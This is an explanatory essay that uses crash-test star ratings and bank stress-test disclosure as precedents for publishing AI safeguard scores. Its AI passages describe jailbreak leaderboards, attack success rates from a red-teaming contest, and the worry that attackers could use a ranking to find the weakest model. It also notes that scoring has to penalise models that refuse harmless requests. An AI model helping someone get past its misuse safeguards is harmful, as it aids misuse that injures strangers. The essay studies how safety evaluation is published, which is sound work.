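# Public comparative safety ratings in cars and banking as precedents for AI safeguard scores

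## What a public safety rating is and what its publisher has to decide

A comparative safety rating is a published result that lets readers rank named products or firms on one common safety test. The most familiar examples are the stars that crash-test programmes award to new cars. Since 2009 regulators have also published test results for named banks, and by late 2026 several organisations were publishing scores for named AI models. These scores show how well each model's defences hold when someone tries to get harmful help from it. Most of the evidence on what publication does comes from cars and banks, which have a long track record, because the AI scores are too new to have much of one.

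### What makes a result comparative

A result is comparative when every subject takes the same test and somebody other than the maker publishes the results by name on a common scale. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) uses the example of Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, which meet all of these conditions. An inspector uses a 100-point checklist, deducting points for problems such as rodent droppings and unsafe food storage, and the restaurant must show the resulting A, B or C in its front window. A passer-by can choose between two restaurants without knowing anything about hygiene inspection.

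Many published safety results lack one of these features. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, left model names off the results of its draft test of resistance to attack, in line with its policy for benchmarks still in development. Readers could learn how much attacks degrade safety in general, but they could not use the results to choose a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does name companies and grades them from A to F, but the grades come from experts' judgement of each company across several domains, not from a single test of a product. Developers' own reports tend to lack the common scale. Until recently, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), laboratories described their defences in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its previous version. Such reports can show improvement, but readers cannot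 use them to compare one company's model with another's.

Giving every product "the same test" is also difficult. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores proprietary models through the developer's own service, and open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) on local machines without any separate safety filter, to copy how a motivated person would reach each model. That seems the right comparison for risk, but each score then describes a model plus its route of access, so the scores don't rank the models alone. Tests also change over time. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, updates its criteria every three years and lets each rating expire after six because the standard has changed by then. Five-star ratings from different years are comparable only if the criteria changed little in between.

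### Cars, banks and AI models

A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, usually as stars. Euro NCAP gives cars zero to five stars for how well they protect people in a crash, help to avoid one, and let rescuers do their work afterwards. A car with zero stars meets the regulations and can legally be sold, but it lacks important modern safety technology, so the scale mostly measures safety beyond what the law requires. Up to 2025, a car's weakest area also capped its overall rating, which stopped makers from offsetting a poor result in one area with an excellent one in another. In the United States, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs its own crash tests and rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

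A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and whether enough would remain. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the US Federal Reserve to test the largest institutions every year. Goldstein and Sapra (2012), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, call publication perhaps one of the most controversial features of the tests, since supervisors keep the results of ordinary bank examinations confidential. They also distinguish between making sure that each bank can survive its own losses and making sure that the banking system as a whole can survive a crisis. Publishing results in a form that helps the system can harm an individual bank.

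An AI safeguard score is a published measure, comparable across models, of how well a model's misuse safeguards resist attack. Misuse safeguards, such as trained refusal, input and output filters, and account monitoring, stop a model from helping with harmful acts. A jailbreak is an input written to get past those safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyber attack, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of them. FAR.AI's score is the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its own toolkit, which varied more than a hundredfold among the four models in its first ranking.

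The more common unit is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that get past the safeguards. This rate does not measure what a skilled and patient attacker could do. In one public contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site where that company publishes safety results for named models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke through 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever broke through. Some people no doubt sent very few messages, but the average was well over a thousand each, and if every message had carried the same 2.8% chance, nearly anyone who sent that many would have succeeded.

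### How a published score can change anything

A score has no effect until somebody acts on it. Fung and colleagues describe a cycle in which users of the information change their choices, and the rated firms then change their conduct to compete for those users. The restaurant grades, for example, gave diners facts they cared about at the door, when they were choosing where to eat. Research that Fung and colleagues cite suggests that hygiene improved and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell significantly.

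Makers may also act before any buyer responds, to protect their reputation or because a bad result shows them what to repair. *Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) distinguishes these two routes in health care, where patients and purchasers can choose among providers and providers can change their own care. It concludes that neither route worked reliably, because users lacked the skill, knowledge or motivation to choose by the data and providers often lacked the organisational capacity to improve. The second obstacle may be smaller in AI. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use defences against those attacks in their products.

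A third channel is pressure from investors and lenders, which economists call market discipline. It matters most for banks. If a test reveals that a bank is taking large risks, the prices of its shares and debt should fall, and managers who expect that will take fewer risks.

Finally, a score can work through regulators, who can use it to decide where to intervene. American mortgage disclosure grew into such a tool, and regulators may now weigh a bank's published lending record when it asks to merge with another. FAR.AI proposes that governments require a minimum level of safeguards in public procurement. Publication also puts pressure on the regulator. Goldstein and Sapra describe it as a commitment device, because outsiders who can see which banks failed can ask what the supervisor did about it.

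These channels will not matter equally in every field. Car buyers ride in the cars they choose, but the victims of AI misuse are mostly strangers to whoever bought access to the model, and a buyer may care more that the model readily answers ordinary questions. Artificial Analysis, which wants its index to help people choose models, counts answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. This also brings the score closer to what buyers want. Buyers probably still have less influence here than in the car market, so AI safeguard scores have to rely more on reputation and regulators.

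### How it can fail

A public rating can fail because nobody uses it, or because people use it for a different purpose than its publisher intended. Of the 15 American disclosure systems that Fung and colleagues analysed, some were highly effective, some moderately effective, and some ineffective. The Ash Center's *Full Disclosure*, which analysed 18 policies, found that such schemes were frequently ineffective or counterproductive. For example, the government wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they cut calories and often didn't cut saturated fat.

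Gaming, which means raising a score without lowering the risk it should measure, is worse because it makes the score look like a success. A bank can do it by choosing loans that look good in the test but do worse over the long run, or by selling assets at a bad price beforehand. Goldstein and Sapra explain the incentive with a model by Gigler and colleagues, in which a manager chooses between a project that pays early and one that is worth more in total. Investors see the early cash but not which project produced it, so frequent reporting rewards the worse choice. If investors could see the choice, the incentive would disappear. Under any rating, gaming probably benefits the maker when readers can see the result but not how the maker got it.

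Publication can also bring down a weak firm before anyone has repaired it. A bank's short-term creditors each want to leave if the others are leaving, so a public result affects them twice, once as news about the bank and again as a clue to what everyone else is about to do. In a model by Morris and Shin, which Goldstein and Sapra apply to stress tests, the weight that a creditor puts on private information is

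$$w = \frac{\beta(1-r)}{\beta(1-r)+\alpha}$$

where $\beta$ is the precision of the private information, $\alpha$ the precision of the public result, and $r$ (between 0 and 1) the strength of the wish to act like the others. The public result gets the remaining weight, $1-w$. Suppose that both kinds of information are equally precise. With $r=0$ each gets half the weight, which is correct. With $r=0.5$ the public result gets two thirds, and with $r=0.8$ five sixths, although it is no more accurate than before. A noisy test can therefore do real harm even if it is unbiased.

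Some evidence suggests that lenders behave like this. In 1998 Argentina's public credit registry extended its coverage to 540,000 smaller borrowers. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini found that lenders who already had negative information about such a borrower cut their lending once they heard that other lenders would see it too, even though they had learned nothing new about the borrower.

The last failure involves readers who want to do harm. American laws disclosed where convicted sex offenders lived so that neighbours could keep watch, but some neighbours used the addresses for vigilante attacks. A ranking of safeguards could be misused in a similar way, because an attacker could use it to pick the model that a careful buyer would avoid. FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, and concludes that the field's security depends heavily on the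 weakest capable model within reach. It is uncertain how much a ranking would add to what attackers could find by trial and error, but it may not be much, because there are only a handful of leading models to try.

### Why the three cases differ

Blackwell proved in 1951 that a single decision-maker never expects to do worse with finer information, which supports the intuition that more information is always better. Goldstein and Sapra point out that the result assumes that disclosure doesn't change the facts and that no other players are reacting at the same time.

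Crash tests come closest to meeting those assumptions, because road accidents are not aimed at a car's weak points. Carmakers do respond to the test, though, so they can still game it. Banks depart further from the theorem, because creditors act for themselves and watch one another. But creditors do not usually want the bank to fail, and a credible promise to fix its problems can persuade them to stay. An attacker on an AI model looks for failures and switches methods when one does not work, and neither cars nor banks face a close counterpart. The car evidence is therefore the best guide to how makers respond to a rating, and the bank evidence is a better guide to the damage that publication itself can cause.

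### The decisions, in order

Anyone considering publishing a safeguard score, or judging a published one, needs to answer six questions. The later questions matter only if the answers to the earlier ones are at least somewhat encouraging.

1. Does publication change the product? Rising scores are not enough, since products may have been improving anyway. A good answer compares makers or periods with and without published results, and finds a difference in the design itself.

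2. Does the score predict harm? The term for this is predictive validity, the degree to which a test result agrees with harm that later occurs outside the test. For cars, an answer would be lower rates of death and injury in better-rated models, after allowing for who drives them and how. For AI it would take records of real misuse, matched to the models involved.

3. How would gaming show? The publisher needs a second measurement that makers did not prepare for. If results collapse when the test changes slightly, the makers had fitted the product to the test.

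4. Should the weak be named? When American regulators were about to release their 2009 bank results, the economic policy adviser Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public*, set a small chance of a panic against a much larger chance of somewhat better-informed markets, and came down for release. An answer has to put some estimate on both sides. It also has to say what backstop exists, meaning money or authority arranged in advance to repair a firm that the test shows to be weak. Goldstein and Sapra suggest announcing the repair together with the bad news, or publishing only totals across banks, at the cost of weaker discipline on each one.

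5. How much of the test should makers and the public see beforehand? Goldstein and Sapra advised the Federal Reserve to keep its models secret so that banks could not "study to the test", as Chicago Booth Review (2014) reports, while publishing detail on each bank's exposures so that outsiders could spot cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. A usable answer goes part by part through the method, the items and the scoring rules, and says who would gain from seeing each.

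6. What should the publisher release, when, and to whom? "Publish" and "withhold" are both too coarse here. Developers could get the details first and the public a score later, or regulators could see names while everyone else sees totals. The answer should specify the figures, the audience and the date for each release, along with what would make the publisher hold a result back.

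## Did published crash tests change how cars were built?

Carmakers changed their designs in response to published crash tests, and some probably started before the first results came out. The best evidence is the timing of redesigns, the spread of safety features ahead of legal deadlines, and the parts of the car that hardly improved even though testers rated them too.

### A faster test in place of a stricter rule

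In the late 1970s American law required new cars to meet a crash test at 30 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, wanted makers to go further but had no realistic prospect of raising the legal speed. It had issued its airbag rule, which used the 30 mph test, only in July 1977, after ten years of controversy. Instead, the agency took up a suggestion from two of its engineers, Jim Hackney and Ken Digges, to crash cars at 35 mph and publish the results. Joan Claybrook, who ran the agency, recounted this in a 2019 speech, which the Australian road-safety programme NRSPP has put online. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the extra 5 mph gave the car about 36% more energy to absorb.

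A conversation with Pete Estes, the president of General Motors, in the spring of 1978 convinced Claybrook that buyers needed such a test. Estes told her that GM checked compliance at only 31 mph. She had assumed that carmakers tested at 4 or 5 mph above the minimum, so that manufacturing variation would not push any car below it.

The programme had no budget, so the agency ran its ordinary enforcement crashes at 35 mph. Meeting the criteria at that speed also proved that a car complied with the law, so only cars that failed needed a second crash at 30 mph. According to Car Safety Dance's *Part 1 Early Years 1979 1986* (2012), a blog history of the programme, a car passed if both front dummies had a head injury score below 1,000 and a chest deceleration below 60 times gravity. The driver dummy's head injury score averaged 1,223 across the 25 vehicles tested in 1979.

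Claybrook also recalled a lunch at a 1978 conference in Paris, where she warned the Japanese makers that their cars did badly at 35 mph and that the agency would publish results by make and model. By her account, they began improving their cars almost immediately and had statements about the upgrades ready when the results came out. If so, they acted before any buyer had seen a score, but the dates are doubtful. She placed the first press conference in early spring 1979, whereas Car Safety Dance dates the first test to 21 May and the first results to 15 October. Her Senate testimony of 28 March that year, *Statement of Joan Claybrook* (Claybrook, 1979), still described crashworthiness ratings as work in progress, which fits the later dates better. The poor results behind the Paris warning must have come from earlier research crashes, unless, forty years later, she conflated some events.

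American carmakers were less impressed. In the summer of 1980, a Ford vice president told Jack Gillis, a young NHTSA employee, that safety doesn't sell, because buyers who claimed to care about it ignored it in the showroom. Gillis ran his own focus groups, as Motherboard reports in *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*. He found that people did ignore safety when they chose a car, but because they mistakenly believed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were about equally safe. A comparative rating could correct the second belief. Gillis put the crash test results into a free booklet, *The Car Book*, in which most cars failed, and 450,000 viewers of one television show asked for a copy.

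The next administration stopped publishing the booklet, although the crash tests continued and Gillis kept publishing it privately. For roughly a decade, NHTSA did little to bring the results to buyers' attention. In 1991 Congress told it to find ways to make the public more aware of them, according to a report for the agency, which was then crashing about 37 new vehicles a year.

### The offset test and the European stars

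IIHS began its own ratings in 1995 with a different frontal crash test. The federal test drove the full width of the car into a barrier. In the IIHS test, only 40% of the front, on the driver's side, hit a deformable barrier at 40 mph, so a smaller part of the structure had to absorb the crash. IIHS also measured how far the front of the car pushed into the cabin, which the federal programme did not. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) explains that this intrusion matters because a dummy represents only one body size in one seating position.

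Euro NCAP followed on 4 February 1997, with a similar 40 mph offset crash and a 30 mph side impact. Carmakers had fought to keep European funding away from it. The Independent's *Nice car*, published the day after the launch, reported that the EU's industry commissioner, Martin Bangemann, had warned safety organisations in writing that such tests could damage the "brand image" of European manufacturers. The first tests rated seven small cars on a scale of up to four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three, the Vauxhall Corsa, Nissan Micra, Fiat Punto and Renault Clio two, and the Rover 100 one.

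The industry's spokesman, Roger King, said the testers had designed the tests "on purpose so that cars fail them", and that cars not built to such standards could not possibly meet them. Rover objected, correctly, that the tests were more severe than the law required. The coming official test would use 35 mph, and The Irish Times' *Rover 100 comes out worst in UK safety test* reported that the new EU rules would not take effect until October 2003. Adrian Hobbs, whose laboratory ran the crashes, replied that the testers had to consider speeds at which people were likely to die.

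The best-known version of the objection is that no car could ever earn four stars. This version comes mostly from later accounts by the programme's backers, such as *Euro NCAP Crash Tests* by the AA, a British motoring organisation that helped found the programme, but it is close to what King said at the time. But only five months after the launch, the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). Its windscreen pillar moved back 48 mm in the frontal crash, compared with 488 mm for the Rover's.

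Five months is too short to redesign a car, so the S40 is no evidence that publication had changed anything yet. It shows only that existing engineering could reach the top mark, at least in a car half again as heavy as the Rover. The European Commission describes a steady stream of four-star cars from July 1997 and a first five-star car, the Renault Laguna, in June 2001. The first five-star small car, the Renault Modus, followed in November 2004, although sceptics had also called five stars too demanding for small cars.

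### What happened to the Rover 100

In the popular account, Rover stopped selling the Rover 100 because of its rating. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* says sales collapsed and Rover withdrew the car six months after the results, while the AA says it went off sale within a few months.

Sources from the time do not support this timetable. Honest John's *Rover 100 ends* (1997) dates the last car built to 23 December 1997, more than ten months after the test. Prince's *Farewell to the Metro* (1998) puts the end of production in February 1998 and adds that a last batch was still on sale. Prince attributes the demise of the car, launched in 1980 as the Austin Mini Metro, to falling sales, a dated design and stronger competitors, and does not mention the crash test.

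Four days after the results, Green (1997), in *It was said that if front ends were safe in 40mph shunts*, wrote that the Rover 100 was still on sale purely because Rover had lacked the resources to replace it, and hoped that the findings would "speed the death process a little". The results may have had about that much effect. Euro NCAP had noted that a little improvement would lift the car to two stars, but a maker has little reason to re-engineer a 17-year-old design that it already wants to replace. The Rover 100 is therefore weak evidence that ratings make firms build better cars. At most, it suggests that a bad score can lead a maker to retire a product sooner when it has already mostly given up on it.

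### How far the ratings rose

*Study* (2011), a report in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, gives the clearest before-and-after figures for one test, the side crash that IIHS added in 2003. In that test, a 3,300 lb barrier with a front shaped like an SUV's hits the car at 31 mph. The table shows the report's figures alongside those for two other programmes.

| Programme | Early results | Later results | Source |
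|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS side test | About a third "good" in the first two years | 78% of tested designs on sale in January 2011; about 90% of rated vehicles by model year 2012 | Automotive Fleet; Schumacher and colleagues |
| US federal ratings | Most cars in the first *Car Book* failed | 73% of 353 cars had five stars in model year 2020, and all but one of the rest had four | *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless* |
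| Euro NCAP, occupants | No car above three stars out of four in the first batch | Five stars typical about a decade later | European Commission |

Only the figures in the first row are directly comparable, because the federal programme moved from pass or fail to stars and added new kinds of crash, and Euro NCAP added a fifth star. Even the IIHS figures count designs rather than cars sold, so they are a better measure of what makers offered than of what was on the road.

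The bunching at the top is roughly what a graded scale would be expected to produce. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, point out that a maker just below a threshold gains a lot from a small improvement, while a maker already above it gains nothing visible from improving further. GAO's *Vehicle Safety*, a review by Congress's audit office, found this problem in the federal programme, where scores had risen until ratings hardly differed, which left makers with little incentive to improve.

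### Separating publication from everything else

Measuring the effect of published crash tests would require comparing the rated cars with the cars that makers would have built without ratings. Nobody can observe the second group, but some comparisons approximate it better than others.

The best evidence that published crash tests changed how cars were built is probably a break in the trend of test scores. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), an abstract from a health economics conference, sorts vehicles by the year of their last redesign and compares their scores in the IIHS frontal test. Among vehicles designed before 1995, newer designs scored no better than older ones, but from 1995, when the ratings began, newer designs scored steadily better. If ordinary progress explained the improvement, the earlier designs should have improved too. Makers also redesigned significantly more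 vehicles in 1995 than in the years before or after, which suggests they were preparing for a programme IIHS had already announced. A redesign usually takes years, so some of that increase may be coincidence, but the change in trend doesn't depend on it.

This comparison shows that carmakers started designing for the offset crash. Determining whether people then survived real crashes more often requires road crash records.

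Another approach is to compare cars with similar safety equipment. Schumacher and colleagues compared "good" cars with lower-rated ones only among cars that had frontal airbags and, from certain model years, side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids. They tried starting the side airbag and stability control requirements when the regulator proposed each rule, when it made the rule final, and when all cars had to comply. The estimated benefit was similar in all three cases, and not much different with no equipment restrictions. So the presence of airbags and stability control probably does not explain most of the difference between "good" cars and the rest.

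The weak point is the assumption that, without the ratings, the share of "good" cars would have stayed where it was near the start of each test. This credits the ratings with every later rise in the share, including any that rules or ordinary progress would have brought anyway. NHTSA was more cautious in a 2024 review that the IIHS study discusses. It attributed lives saved to a testing programme only for the first few years of the federal one, because later improvements overlapped with technologies it had already counted. IIHS is also judging its own programme. The study does understate one part of the effect, because the side ratings encouraged makers to fit side airbags and it compares only cars that have them. But the fixed baseline seems like the larger problem, so the result is best read as a generous estimate.

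#### Features ahead of the law

Side airbags are a useful test case because the dates are known. IIHS began its side crash test in 2003. The regulator proposed a tougher side-impact rule in May 2004, made it final in September 2007, and required full compliance only by model year 2015. The rule did not name side airbags, but makers met it by fitting them. In January 2011, about four years before the deadline, 78% of designs were rated "good" in the IIHS test. All of them had head-protecting side airbags, since no car had ever earned that rating without them.

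Carmakers knew from 2004 that a rule was coming, and some would have moved early without any ratings. But a "good" rating also depended on the strength of the car's side, and the 2011 IIHS analysis, which covered only cars with side airbags, still compared ratings from "good" to "poor". The spread of airbags can't account for the whole rise in "good" ratings. The federal programme's side-pole test can't either, because it arrived only for model year 2012, when about 90% of rated vehicles were already "good".

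Roof strength looks like another case, but the side ratings are a more reliable example because Schumacher and colleagues describe the federal roof requirement inconsistently. From 2009, a roof had to withstand at least four times the vehicle's weight before it crushed by five inches to earn a "good" rating. Virtually every vehicle earned one before IIHS dropped the test in 2022. In one passage, they place the updated federal requirement in the low part of the "marginal" range, two grades below "good", which would mean that vehicles exceeded the law by a large margin. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe the requirement as similar to what "good" demanded, which would make the margin small.

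#### The part of the car that protects strangers

Euro NCAP also gave each car a separate star rating for how well its bonnet and bumper protected pedestrians in a collision. These ratings improved far less than the occupant ratings, even though Euro NCAP published both for the same cars. About a decade into the programme, when five stars for occupants had become typical, only one car had ever earned four stars for pedestrians and fewer than 7% had earned three. The European Commission called the industry's response very poor and expected it to improve only once legislation took effect.

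General progress in engineering can't easily explain that gap, since it was available for both parts of the car. Cost and styling might explain some of it, because a bonnet that gives way when a pedestrian's head hits it constrains the shape of the whole front. The simplest explanation is that buyers pay to protect themselves and their families, and makers know it. AI safeguards, like pedestrian protection, mostly protect strangers, so pedestrian stars are probably a closer precedent for safeguard scores than occupant stars, and a less encouraging one. In January 2009, Euro NCAP changed its scheme to include pedestrian protection in a single overall rating, so a maker could no longer advertise a top overall score for occupant protection alone.

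#### Markets without tests

Comparing countries could also show whether publishing crash test results matters. If it does, manufacturers should build weaker cars for markets without published tests than for markets with them. The ideal comparison would be of a single model sold in both kinds of market in the same year.

Safety improvements have broadly followed ratings from region to region. Claybrook said in 2019 that makers often sold cars without airbags, anti-lock brakes or stability control in low- and middle-income countries, decades after ratings had begun in rich ones. The Chevrolet Onix, a bestseller in Latin America, went from zero to five stars in less than a decade once the region had its own programme, Latin NCAP. Car safety law there is generally weak, according to Motherboard, so regulation is a less likely cause than it would be in Europe. But buyers' lower incomes could also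 explain the missing equipment, and some rules may have tightened over the same decade. The Onix shows that a maker could supply a much safer car at a price buyers would pay, but one model is not enough to tell how much of the change was due to published ratings.

### Whether buyers did the pushing

Early evidence that ratings changed what people bought was weak. *Crash test dummies* (Pruitt and Hoffer, 2004) studied NBC's *Dateline* broadcasts of IIHS crash tests, which showed millions of people what happened inside named cars. It found no effect on market shares or on the makers' stock prices, so investors did not expect a televised failure to cost a company noticeable money. The study suggests that one reason was how the broadcasts presented the tests.

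IIHS's own dealer surveys, by contrast, suggest that good ratings increased sales. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* covers the period after the institute introduced a harder frontal test in 2012. Dealers who gave sales figures reported selling 41% more of the well-rated S60 in the week after the announcement than in the week before. In *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise for the Forester, while sales of the Jeep Patriot fell 2%. These figures deserve little weight because they cover very short periods and come only from dealers who answered. Sales of all Subarus also rose 11%, so either the Forester's result helped the whole brand or something else raised sales.

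Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, have a much better design. Safe cars may sell well for other reasons, so comparing the sales of good and bad performers proves little. They use the fact that IIHS changes the requirements for its Top Safety Pick award in most years. One of the eight tests that feed into the award did not count in 2018, for example, but in 2019 a car needed at least an "acceptable" rating on it. A car with identical laboratory results could therefore hold the award one year and miss it the next. Using new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, they hold the individual test results constant and find that the award itself raises demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to about 0.66%. When they applied earlier years' award criteria to the same cars, they found no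 significant effect on current sales, as one would expect if the award was the cause.

Dealers and makers advertise the award, so the 11% includes the effect of their promotion as well as any effect of buyers looking up the ratings themselves. It also measures only the reward for the best cars, not any penalty for the worst. Still, it is large enough to interest a maker. It is also compatible with the *Dateline* result, because a television segment shows one crash that viewers have to remember when they next buy a car, while a dealer can show a simple mark like the award to someone who is already choosing.

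Showing buyers the ratings at the point of sale seems to matter, and publishers have often had to fight for it. When Euro NCAP launched, the British government would not force dealers to display the results, and a spokesman for a large dealership group said it would be awkward for a Rover dealer to admit that its car was less safe. American law later put the federal ratings on the price sticker of every new car. Claybrook considered this crucial because dealers rarely volunteered the information.

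Published ratings seem to have had little effect on some models. In 2017, twenty years after the first published results, Euro NCAP gave the Ford Mustang two stars in the same release in which two Volvos earned five. Mustang buyers presumably chose the car for reasons other than safety.

Carmakers seem to have acted without waiting for buyers to respond. The burst of redesigns in 1995 came as the IIHS ratings began, before sales could have responded. The trend in test scores also broke that year, although the *Dateline* study found that broadcasts of IIHS crash tests shifted neither sales nor share prices. If Claybrook's recollection is right, in the late 1970s the Japanese companies had also acted without waiting for buyers. Fear of damage to their brands' reputations could explain this, and Bangemann's letter shows that the industry's supporters took that risk seriously.

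Buyers may still matter, because a maker that redesigns a car before the first results may be forecasting how buyers will react. That forecast could be too pessimistic and still lead to a safer car. The timing suggests that much of the effect can come from announcing a test, provided that makers believe the results will appear under their names and have enough time to change the car first.

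## Checking a rating against deaths and injuries on the road

Carmakers redesigned their cars for the tests, but that saved lives only if cars that do well in the laboratory also do well on the road. Researchers have been checking this since the early 1980s, and most have found that better-rated cars protect the people in them better. Estimates of how much lower the risk of death is in the best-rated cars than in the worst-rated range from about 12% to 70%. For trucks, there is no link between ratings and protection.

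### Pairing the two cars in one crash

Deaths per registered car, the most obvious check on a rating, mostly reflect who drives the car. Kahane (1994), who compared the federal crash tests with road deaths for NHTSA, gives the example of high-performance cars popular with young men, which have an exceptionally high rate of fatal crashes even when they protect people as well as other models do. Grush, Marsh and South compared death rates this way in 1983. Cars that had passed the head-injury criterion in the first federal tests had 207 driver deaths per million car-years, and cars that had failed had 217, with a wide spread within each group.

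Collisions between two cars avoid most of this problem. Both cars are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which driver had been the more careful one up to that point. The researcher collects crashes between a better-rated car and some other car, and sorts them by who was hurt:

- $x_1$ is the number of crashes that injured both drivers.
- $x_2$ is the number that injured only the driver of the better-rated car.
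- $x_3$ is the number that injured only the other driver.

The relative risk for the better-rated car is then

$$R = \frac{x_1+x_2}{x_1+x_3}$$

The numerator counts every crash that injured the better-rated car's driver, and the denominator counts every crash that injured the other driver. Crashes that hurt nobody can be left out because both cars were in the same total number of crashes, so that total cancels. This helps because police often keep no record of crashes without injuries.

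In an invented example, 20 crashes injured both drivers, 50 injured only the driver of the better-rated car, and 80 injured only the other driver. Then $R = 70/100$, so the better-rated car's driver had a 30% lower risk. Because chance has a large effect with only 150 crashes, the usual formula for paired counts gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the reduction, from 9% to 46%. With 1,500 crashes in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 36%.

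Mass complicates the comparison, because two cars of different weight don't share the severity of a crash equally. In a collision, each car's change of velocity is

$$\Delta v_1 = v_{rel}\,\frac{M_2}{M_1+M_2}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the speed at which the cars approach each other, $M_1$ is the mass of the car in question and $M_2$ the mass of the other. If a 1,500 kg car and a 1,000 kg car meet at a combined 100 km/h, the heavier one changes speed by 40 km/h and the lighter one by 60 km/h. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, estimated from 15,901 Swedish crashes that injury risk changes by 7% for every 100 kg.

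Extra weight affects $R$ twice, because it protects the car's own driver and makes the crash worse for the other driver. If the better-rated cars in the invented example were 100 kg heavier than average and their opponents were of average weight, removing both effects would raise $R$ from 0.70 to $0.70 \times 1.07^2$, or about 0.80, so a third of the apparent benefit would have come from weight. A fair check of the test should remove both effects, even though the buyer of a heavy car does benefit from the first, because a crash into a fixed barrier is roughly like hitting a car of the same mass.

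### Head-on collisions in American records

In its 1992 appropriations act, Congress asked NHTSA whether the 35 mph crash tests predicted real deaths and injuries. Kahane's detailed answer used fatal head-on collisions between passenger cars of model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore belts. NHTSA staff found 396 collisions in which each car matched one that the agency had crash-tested.

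Kahane adjusted for the age and sex of the drivers as well as the weights of the two cars, using formulas fitted to the crash records to predict how many driver deaths to expect in each group of cars. In fatal collisions between 3,000 lb cars driven by 20-year-old men and 2,500 lb cars driven by 50-year-old women, the formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women as among the men.

In 125 of the collisions, one car's dummy had recorded a chest deceleration above 56 times gravity in the test and the other car's had not. The formulas predicted 68.2 deaths among the drivers of the worse-scoring cars, and 80 died. They predicted 77.6 among the drivers of the better-scoring cars, and 74 died. The reduction in risk for the better-scoring cars was therefore

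$$1-\frac{74/80}{77.6/68.2} = 19\%$$

Kahane reports eight ways of separating good scores from poor ones, and all gave statistically significant reductions, from 14% to 26%. The headline figure of 20% to 25% comes from a composite of the head, chest and leg readings. It is probably slightly too high, because Kahane chose the composite's weights to fit these same collisions. Under stricter matching rules, which left 310 collisions, those weights were close to the best but no longer the best.

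Leg readings alone separated safer cars from less safe ones about as well as chest readings did, although leg injuries seldom kill. Kahane did not fully understand why, but noted that well-designed cars tend to score well on everything. If that is the explanation, the leg reading was a sign of careful design overall. That sign is useful as long as makers have no reason to improve the leg reading by itself.

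Newer cars also did better on the road. In 241 collisions between a car from 1979–82 and one from 1983–91, the newer car's driver had a 22% lower risk of death after the same adjustments. Kahane did not try to estimate how much of this improvement NHTSA's programme had caused. In *Highway Safety* (1995), Congress's audit office, the GAO, could not say with certainty that the tests had caused any of it.

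NHTSA was less careful in its press release, where its acting administrator said the tests gave a valid indication of the protection that "various makes and models provide". *An Assessment of the Reliability of the NHTSA New Car Assessment Program* (1995) disputed this, arguing that the differences between good and poor scores were small and that a score was no valid guide to a specific vehicle. The criticism seems right about specific vehicles, but it does not undermine the average result. Kahane had already written that a low-scoring model might turn out safer than a high-scoring one.

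IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes* describes how IIHS also compared ratings from its own offset test with deaths, using 12 years of the federal database of fatal crashes. For head-on crashes between rated vehicles, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) estimated that the driver of a "good" vehicle had 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of a "poor" one (confidence limits 28% to 91%). A second comparison, of similar vehicles rated "good" and "poor" in two-vehicle crashes, put the difference at 34%, which was not statistically significant.

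Part of the gap between the 74% and Kahane's much smaller figure comes from using odds. Every crash in these records killed somebody, so death is common in the data, and the percentage fall in the odds is larger than the percentage fall in risk. If 70 of every 100 drivers of "poor" vehicles died in such crashes, 74% lower odds would mean about 38 deaths per 100 drivers of "good" vehicles, which is 46% fewer.

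### What the European stars predicted

Lie and Tingvall applied the pairing method to Swedish police reports from January 1994 to March 2000. They compared each group of rated cars with the other cars they had hit, so differences between the groups appear as differences in $R$ between rows. The table covers crashes that caused severe or fatal injury.

| Cars | Both drivers injured | Only this car's driver | Only the other driver | R | R with weight effects removed |
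|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 343 | 411 | 473 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 55 | 80 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 68 | 59 | 140 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 20 | 11 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

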